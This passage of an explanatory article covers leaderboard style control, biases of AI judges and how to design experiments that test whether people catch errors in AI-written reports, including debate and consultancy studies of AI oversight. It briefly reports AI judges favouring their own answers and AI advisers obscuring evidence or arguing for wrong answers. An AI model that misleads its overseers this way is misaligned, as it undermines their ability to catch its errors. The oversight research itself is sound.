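Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes, to see whether these moves brought the ranking closer to the models' abilities. The broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the raw ranking was 0.717, where 1 would mean the same order. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and the full adjustment lowered it to 0.635. Agreement fell on all seven benchmarks after the formatting adjustment and on six after the full one.

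These results don't show that adjustment made the ranking worse. For the formatting adjustment, the margin of error on every benchmark included zero change, and the seven results aren't independent because the benchmarks share many of the same models. The benchmarks also test abilities such as advanced mathematics and programming, which may matter little to someone who wants help with a letter. Still, if style control mainly removed a bias that hid the models' real abilities, agreement with the benchmarks should have risen, and there is no sign that it did.

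The Epoch comparison of 38 models also left out some of the models that moved most. On the live site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th, and neither was in the comparison. Anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model would find the new order more plausible, but their prior belief doesn't test whether it is right.

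Zilinskas works at Compar:IA, which turns style control on by default, so the result is unflattering to his own site. He and his colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side and describing the adjustment as a choice, rather than as a way to recover the true ranking.

### When adjustment removes quality

Two simple causal diagrams show why the data can't settle the matter. An arrow means "affects".

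- **Padding:** wordy habits → length → vote
- **Completeness:** knowledge → completeness → vote, and completeness → length

In one case, a model adds words that say nothing new, and people vote for the longer answer because it looks thorough. Controlling for length then removes an undeserved advantage. In another, people vote for an answer because it covers what they need, and covering it takes more words. Length itself doesn't affect these votes, but it still predicts them, so the software gives it a positive weight. The adjustment then removes some of the credit the model earned for completeness.

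Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests with model B, and its answers are longer by one standard deviation on average. Winning 60% of the time corresponds to a gap of 0.405 between their ratings. Style control subtracts Chatbot Arena's 2025 weight for length, 0.238, leaving 0.167, which corresponds to winning about 54% of the time. This removes more than half of A's lead, which is right if A pads its answers. But if A wrote more because it told a hospital manager how many patients each ward had readmitted, the adjustment penalises the more useful answer. Style control can't distinguish these cases, because the votes and word counts would be the same in both.

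The formula does avoid giving length credit merely because the best models happen to be wordy. It gives every model its own rating, so the weight for length comes mainly from how a model's answers vary around its usual length. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out the models' identities, the figure for bold text in the full analysis was 29.1% instead of 11.0%. But a model probably writes more on questions where it has more to say, so length can still stand in for completeness.

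Adjusting for waiting time raises the same problem. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (September 2025) describes a ranking that adjusts for length, formatting and how long each answer takes to load. People tended to prefer slower answers, and Scale AI suggests that they take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But some models are slow because they reason at length before answering, and the reasoning versions of Claude did better than the ordinary ones on difficult questions. Adjusting for loading time alone dropped the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, while adjusting for length and formatting as well put it third. The loading-time adjustment may have removed some of the benefit of the reasoning.

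In the report's raw figures, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. These figures don't account for which models wrote the answers, so they overstate the effect of length if better models also write longer answers.

Style control can also remove too little of the effect of presentation, because it adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. Chatbot Arena's first version did not adjust for tone. Confident wording, citations and humour could all win votes without appearing in the formula. If developers train models to rank higher after adjustment, they have less reason to add length and more reason to add features the formula omits. Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar shift when they penalised long answers in training and the model became more confident.

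Statistical corrections also simplify by giving each feature a single weight. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. One average weight will therefore correct too little for some votes and too much for others.

Zilinskas and colleagues point out that an experiment that randomly changed the formatting of otherwise identical answers would show whether formatting itself wins votes. Someone would still have to decide whether those votes were deserved. A preference for headings or diagrams isn't necessarily a bias, because headings can help a reader find the right number, and diagrams helped students locate faulty steps in Zhou and colleagues' maths experiment.

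### What a vote leaves out

Even if style control worked perfectly, the ratings would still measure preference, not reliance. If two systems both give the hospital manager the same wrong readmission rate of 8%, she can still vote for one of them. Votes therefore can't show how often people accept wrong answers.

The company behind Chatbot Arena accepts part of this criticism. In July 2026, Arena said that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow and laborious. It introduced a ranking that combines votes with the correctness of claims in a sample of answers. This adjustment is off by default, and Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains how to find it in a menu of corrections.

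This should lower the rating of a model that wins votes with appealing but false answers, but it doesn't measure how often people fell for such answers. Arena could use the same checks to report how often the less accurate answer won, and whether it won more often when it was longer or better formatted. These figures would still be evidence about preference, but they would show whether people's preferences lead them towards errors.

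Behaviour can be a better measure of reliance than votes. Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked AI agents, partly by signals such as whether people download the files an agent makes and how often they ask it to try again. Someone who downloads a file has at least found it worth keeping, though perhaps only to check it.

### AI judges in place of people

AI judges are cheaper than people and don't get tired, but they have their own biases about presentation. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI judges, all now superseded, with human votes on about 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions. Its statistical model treats an AI judge's score as human preference plus adjustments for features such as length. A negative adjustment means people value the feature more than the AI judge does, and a positive one means they value it less.

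All six judges gave less weight to length and more to bold text than people did. They also gave less credit for creative and engaging answers. The gap for length also appeared in a second set of 2,780 answers that people had rated one at a time. The result for bold text agrees with the matched pairs described earlier, in which GPT-4 usually chose the version with bold.

The finding about length is more surprising, because developers often correct AI judges for rating long answers too highly. The finding is consistent with that practice if an AI judge favours long answers, but less than people do. In that case, correcting the judge for length would move its verdicts further from human ones, which helps only if people's preference for length is a mistake.

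These gaps are associations, like the weights in style control, and they may not apply to all kinds of question. When Maia Polo and colleagues looked at technical questions separately, they found no significant differences between people and AI judges, but the smaller sample would have made such differences harder to detect.

Their method can also correct AI judges' scores, using a few dozen or a few hundred human ratings to bring them closer to people's. This helps predict what people will like. But the corrected scores will also reflect any undeserved liking people have for long answers, so the correction can bring back the influence of length that a site hoped to avoid.

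AI judges can also be biased towards their own answers, which Arena reported in September 2026 that they preferred 70% more often than humans did. Combining their verdicts with human votes might offset some of these biases, since people favour length more strongly and AI judges favour bold text more strongly. But the combined ratings would be a compromise between two sets of preferences, and there is no reason to expect the most accurate answers to rank highest.

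## How should a test of human oversight control for presentation?

Researchers can test oversight by showing people the same right and wrong outputs in different presentations and recording which outputs they accept. Votes don't suit this test because they measure what people prefer.

### Six versions of each report

Suppose a hospital wants to test how well its managers check AI-written quarterly reports, like the one that gave a readmission rate of 8% instead of 11%. Each manager reviews 16 one-page reports with access to the hospital's records. Eight are correct, and the other eight each contain one seeded error, a mistake the researchers inserted. For each report, the manager either approves it or marks what is wrong and sends it back. Because a flawed report has only one error, approving it always lets that error through.

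The researchers make a correct and a wrong form of every report, and lay out each form in three ways:

- **Plain:** unformatted text, with any chart in a basic black-and-white style.
- **Deployed:** the layout that staff see in the hospital's own software.
- **Extra-polished:** the deployed layout with better typography, colour and spacing, but no more information.

Comparing the plain and deployed versions shows the effect of the format staff use. The extra-polished version shows whether a redesign that improved only appearance would change anything.

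Each manager should see only one of these presentations. Someone who saw all three would supply more data, but might notice the differences and guess the purpose of the test. For each report, half the managers should see the correct version and half the wrong one. The correct and wrong reports then cover the same topics, so topic can't make one set harder to judge.

The researchers assign source labels separately from the layout. Within each layout, a third of the managers read that the AI system wrote the reports, a third read that the hospital's analysts did, and a third see no label, as a baseline. The researchers should remove logos and product names from all three layouts, because these also indicate a source. If only the polished reports carried them, the test couldn't separate the effect of polish from the effect of branding. Since a style can suggest a source even without a logo,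 it's worth asking managers at the end who they think wrote the reports. The researchers should then explain the false labels to them.

### Choosing the errors

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a useful list of mistakes. In that study, an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs that contained either no error or one wrong figure. The wrong figure might come from an earlier period or another company, cover the year to date instead of the quarter, have two digits swapped, or use the wrong numerator. Most of these have a hospital equivalent, such as last year's readmission rate, another hospital's rate, or a rate that counts only patients who returned to the same ward. These mistakes are plausible, and a manager can check the records to see whether a figure is wrong.

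The researchers should include omissions too, because a report can mislead by leaving something out. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions.

People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to use an AI reviewer to decide which errors people will find hard. A small pilot with managers would be better. It should use the plain layout and drop any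 error that nearly everyone or nearly nobody catches, because those errors leave little room for polish to make a difference.

To count omissions as errors, a test also needs a written rule for what a complete report contains. If the rule requires a note about missing records, a report without that note is wrong. Without such a rule, researchers and managers could reasonably disagree about whether a report leaves anything out.

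### Making the claims identical

The safest method is to write the content once and put it in three templates. The researchers list every claim in a report, including units, dates, comparisons and caveats, and store the text and figures in a single file. They shouldn't ask an AI model to write a plain version and a polished one, because rewriting can change the content. Ghafouri and Ferrara, for example, found that their chains of AI summaries lost information.

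The seeded error should go into the same file, so that it appears in the same places in every version. If the text gave 8% but a chart in the polished version still showed 11%, readers of that version would have a clue that other readers lacked.

Design choices can also add claims that aren't in the text. A red tile suggests that a figure is bad, and very large type suggests that a number matters most. If the polished layout shows a rising readmission rate in red, the designers should either describe the rise as a concern in the plain version or use a neutral colour in the polished one. Charts need the same axes in every version.

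Three checks can show whether the versions match:

1. Software extracts the text from each version and confirms that the words and numbers are the same and in the same order.
2. People who don't know the purpose of the test read one version each, without a time limit, and answer questions about it, such as whether the rate rose. If readers of the polished version more often conclude that things are improving, its design is adding a claim.
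3. Another group rates how professional each version looks. If they see no difference, the test can't show much about polish.

The last check is easy to neglect, but Elhamdadi and colleagues' scatterplot results were hard to interpret because a similar check had been inconclusive.

Versions with identical claims may still differ in how easy they are to check. For example, a heading can help a manager find the readmission rate sooner. This is a real effect of presentation, so the researchers should measure it rather than try to remove it. Length, tone and citations are harder to separate from the claims, so they should keep these the same in all three versions and test them in separate experiments.

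### Order and the share of errors

The position of an error can change how people feel about an AI system. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, along with an AI system's verdict on whether each image was a threat or harmful. For most participants, the system wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The rest saw no mistake. Participants then rated their trust out of 5.

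Trust was lowest when the mistake came last, at 3.01, but only slightly higher when it came first, at 3.11. Severity made a large difference to late mistakes, with trust at 2.72 after a final mistake that people considered severe and 3.35 after a minor one. When Freel and colleagues compared individual conditions, they found significant differences only in the half of the experiment with a military setting. They measured trust after the last image but did not test whether people would have accepted the system's verdicts, so the effect on reliance is unknown.

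The hospital can address this by giving each manager a new random order. With only 16 reports, chance could still put more errors at the end for one presentation than for another, so the researchers should balance the first and last positions across the groups. They should also withhold feedback until the test is over, because feedback made people warier of a bad adviser in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

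A test in which half the reports are wrong probably has far more errors than everyday work, and managers may notice and become suspicious of everything. A rate of one error in ten would be more realistic, but each manager would then have to read 80 reports to see eight errors. A reasonable compromise is to keep half the reports wrong and tell managers that some may contain errors, without saying how many. They will probably still be more alert than usual, so the hospital should put more weight on the differences between presentations than on the exact share of errors that managers missed.

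### What to record

| Outcome | How to record it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct and wrong reports | Managers approve each report or send it back | How many errors get through, and how much good work managers reject |
| Sensitivity and leniency | Researchers calculate both from the two acceptance rates | Whether managers differ in checking skill or in readiness to approve |
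| Time | Software times each review | Whether polish leads to shorter reviews |
| Checks | Software logs which records managers open | Whether managers looked at the evidence against a wrong figure |
| Final decision | Managers write down the figure they would give the board | Whether catching an error leads to the right answer |

Some tests count only the errors that reviewers catch. Litvak did not measure false positives, so we can't tell from the 71 catches how well the best system distinguished sound passages from faulty ones. A tool that flagged every sentence would have caught every error except perhaps the omissions. The hospital's test avoids this problem because it includes correct reports, and a manager who sends everything back will reject those too.

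The log of checks helps to explain why a reviewer missed an error. With one lookup, the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught a third of the seeded errors, and with nine it caught them all. It missed errors only when it hadn't looked at the right line. Managers may also miss errors they have looked at. If managers with the polished version open fewer records, the hospital could require them to check the main figure every time. That rule won't help if they open the right record and still approve the wrong figure.

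Review time is harder to interpret, because a faster review may mean that a clear layout helped the manager find the right number or that the manager didn't bother to look. Researchers can usually tell which from the log and the verdicts.

Researchers should record the final figure because a manager who rejects the report's 8% and then tells the board 12% has caught the error but still misinformed the board. They should also record whether managers marked the right passage, since someone can reject a wrong report for a bad reason. But researchers should calculate sensitivity from the choice to approve or send back, because managers make that choice for both correct and wrong reports.

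### Why trust ratings are not enough

A questionnaire can supplement these measures but can't replace them. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, most people followed an adviser that had always been wrong, even though they said they were unlikely to take its advice. Freel and colleagues' results also suggest that a rating at the end of a session can depend on whatever happened last.

A single trust rating covers a system's right and wrong outputs together, so if polish raises it by half a point, the managers might be approving more errors, more correct reports or both. Correll and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting agreement, over-reliance and trust separately in their study of an unfair model. The hospital should do the same, and ask about trust only after the last verdict so that the question doesn't influence the reviews.

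### Does polish affect errors more than correct work?

Comparing acceptance percentages can make greater leniency look like a loss of checking skill. In the invented example from the start, polish raised acceptance by 8 percentage points for correct outputs and 15 for wrong ones, even though sensitivity hardly changed. The same increase in leniency moves a rate near 50% much further than one near 80%, because more of a bell curve lies near its middle.

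The comparison should therefore use standard normal scores. A mixed-effects probit model does this for all the judgements at once:

z(P(approve)) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃CS + u + v

C is +½ for a correct report and −½ for a wrong one. S is 1 for the polished layout and 0 for the plain one. The terms u and v allow for the fact that some managers approve more than others and some reports are easier to approve. Each of the other terms has a direct meaning:

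- b₀ is leniency with the plain layout (the criterion c with its sign reversed).
- b₁ is sensitivity with the plain layout.
- b₂ is the increase in leniency due to polish.
- b₃ is the change in sensitivity due to polish.

In the invented example, ignoring u and v, b₂ is 0.36 and b₃ is −0.05, so almost the whole effect is leniency. If polish instead made errors harder to see without changing leniency, b₂ would be close to zero and b₃ would be clearly negative.

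The researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss of sensitivity would matter, and report the estimate of b₃ with its margin of error. An estimate that is "not significant" could mean that there was no loss or that the test was too small to detect one. If the hospital cares only about how many errors reach the board, the main outcome is the acceptance rate for wrong reports, regardless of which term is responsible.

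### How many reviewers?

Suppose managers approve 40% of the wrong reports with the plain layout, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 50% with the deployed one. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (the power of the test), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of independent judgements for each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.40)² ≈ 384

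The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the yes-or-no verdicts vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference the hospital wants to detect. Halving that difference would therefore require about four times as many judgements.

Eight verdicts from one manager carry less information than eight from different people, because a trusting manager will tend to approve them all. The correction for this multiplies the required sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. If each manager judges eight wrong reports and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. The hospital then needs about 653 judgements, or 82 managers, in each group, which makes 246 managers for a test of three presentations.

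Only the wrong reports count towards this total, so the eight correct ones are extra work. The correlation is also a guess. If it were 0.3, the hospital would need 149 managers in each group, so a pilot to estimate it would be worthwhile.

Sixteen careful reviews may take too long. If each manager gets half as many wrong reports, four, the multiplier falls to 1.3 and the hospital needs 125 managers per group instead of 82, about 50% more.

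The hospital can use the same 246 managers to test the source labels, because about 82 of them will see each label. But only about 27 will see each combination of label and layout, which is too few to find out whether polish matters more when the reports appear to come from AI. If the hospital wants to compare all three layouts, it should use a stricter significance threshold than 5% for each comparison, which would require about a third more people. It can avoid needing the extra people by choosing plain against deployed as the main comparison in advance.

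Detecting a change in sensitivity takes more data. Suppose polish raised acceptance of wrong reports from 40% to 50% and left acceptance of correct ones at about 79% or 80%, so that sensitivity fell by 0.3. Detecting this would take about 630 independent judgements of correct reports and 630 of wrong ones for each layout, or about 134 managers per group with the multiplier of 1.7. The true number may be lower, because a manager's general leniency affects both kinds of report and partly cancels out. A fall of 0.1 would need about nine times as many judgements. Correll and colleagues' groups of 27 or 28, with few wrong predictions per person, were far too small to detect such changes.

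All these calculations assume that the seeded errors are typical. If every manager saw the same eight mistakes, the result might depend on one that was unusually easy to miss. The researchers could prepare 48 reports and give each manager a random 16.

### Plain text or the real format?

Many tests can't afford three presentations, and the best choice then depends on the purpose.

Showing all outputs in plain text suits a comparison of what different AI models know, because no model can gain from better slides or more bold type. But removing the formatting may remove features that help people check the output. A test that used only ordinary text would have underestimated the students in Zhou and colleagues' maths experiment, who found more faulty steps with a graph. Plain text can also make reviewers look better than they are, if the real layout would have led them to check less carefully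 and approve more. Finding out which has happened requires testing the real layout too.

Hiding the source prevents a model's reputation from affecting the verdict. This makes sense and has no drawback when researchers compare models, but it suits the hospital less well, because its managers will know which system wrote their reports and may have good reason to rely on its record. If the managers in the test don't know the source, their results may not apply to managers who do.

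Testing the deployed format is most useful for a hospital deciding whether to switch the system on. If managers approve 45% of the errors when they see outputs in that format, the hospital has a problem whether the cause is polish, haste or lack of knowledge. But testing that format alone can't show whether a redesign would help.

For most organisations, the best choice is probably to test two groups, one using the plain layout and the other using the deployed layout. The hospital needs 164 managers for the calculation above, and this design shows how its own layout changes the result. If it can run only one group, it should use the deployed layout and repeat the test after any redesign.

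### What oversight experiments have controlled

Researchers who study how people can supervise very capable AI often compare debate with consultancy. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In consultancy, one AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong about half the time. These experiments deliberately include wrong answers, so they can measure over-reliance, but the advisers' arguments differ in much more than presentation.

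In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultancy. Both set-ups used GPT-4o and three rounds of argument. The researchers screened out claims whose style might give away the answer, but this screening did not cover the arguments, which the AI wrote afterwards. People were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% of the time after a consultancy.

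Their figures for consultancy can be used to separate sensitivity from leniency. People ended up with the adviser's answer about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. That gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.67 and a bias (c) of about −0.66, which is quite lenient. With the same sensitivity and no leniency, they would have been right about 63% of the time. Leniency towards a lone adviser therefore accounts for only about a third of debate's ten-point advantage, though this estimate is rough because it relies on group averages.

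The rest may come from hearing both sides, which is the purpose of debate. But people who saw a debate also read six AI turns instead of three, so they had more text and evidence. A fairer comparison would let the single adviser write twice as much.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) controlled length and order more strictly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They told the AI debaters to use at most 100 words per turn, and swapped the order of the arguments so that neither side gained from its position. Each person judged only one debate, so an earlier one couldn't affect the verdict. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

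People in the debate group started about ten points lower, which gave them more room to improve. The set-ups also differed in that people could question the single adviser but only read the debates.

Both teams asked whether the effects depended on people's existing beliefs, which is a question about an interaction, like the one about polish and errors. Rahman and colleagues found that debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 4.7 points among sceptics. Their test of the interaction, which allowed for repeated judgements by the same person, was not significant (p = 0.13), even with 896 sessions. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 in each of ten groups, to detect a medium-sized interaction, and they recruited 507 across their experiments. Twenty people per group, making one judgement each, would be far too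 few to detect a ten-point difference between two particular groups.

Neither team varied formatting or source labels, so their results can't show how much either one matters. That doesn't undermine a comparison of debate with consultancy, as long as both use the same format, but the accuracy figures might change if people read the same arguments in a polished interface or under a company's name.

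Matching the presentation wouldn't remove an adviser's influence over the content. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in one earlier experiment with human advisers, judges made many of their mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in experiments with AI advisers, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. A stronger model may write more smoothly, but it may also choose better arguments for a wrong answer.

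The experiment in *Confirmation bias* uses a simpler comparison, in which everyone has the same kind of single adviser and some people also get an aid meant to improve their judgement. Researchers could test AI critique the same way, by having a second AI system point out possible flaws in the hospital's reports. But the critique would add text and reading time as well as information, and its mere presence might make managers suspicious. To separate these effects, another group could get a note of the same length, layout and label that only restates the report. If both groups sent back more reports than managers who got no note, but only the critique improved sensitivity, the information in the critique would probably explain the improvement.

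Assisted review, in which people check or finish work with an AI system's help, is closer to what the hospital's managers do. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) applies it to reports of illegal online content. The paper sets out separate hypotheses for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong, and predicts that some types of AI error will do more damage than others. It also predicts how long decisions will take. A test of presentation also needs to separate cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong, but this study compares kinds of AI assistance, not layouts or labels.

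### What European law and guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers automation bias. In the European Commission's current text, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The provision applies as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and it specifically mentions systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions. A tool that only reports readmission rates may not count as high-risk, but the provision describes the hospital manager's situation well.

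A provider might try to meet this requirement with training or a warning on the screen. Article 14 requires providers to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, but it sets no maximum for missed errors and doesn't mention visual polish. Comparing the plain and deployed layouts would provide good evidence of whether an interface allows effective oversight.

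These rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. In general, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

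The most specific official advice on testing comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). In its guide to human oversight, it recommends that systems include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether people notice. The provider builds the mode, and the organisation using the system runs it before launch and as a training exercise. In one of the guide's examples, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark it as an error and give the right dose. The exercise therefore tests both whether the doctor catches the error and whether the final decision is good.

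AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real error. The data and cases should match those the system will handle in practice. The guide does not specify how many errors to plant, how many a reviewer should catch, or how to separate the effect of the layout from the reviewer's skill. It is not binding, and it dates from December 2025, before the EU changed the deadlines. A European standard that covers human oversight was still in development then.

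A forced-error mode would give the hospital most of what it needs. If the provider also let the hospital switch between the plain and deployed layouts, the hospital's managers could take the two-group test in the software they already use.
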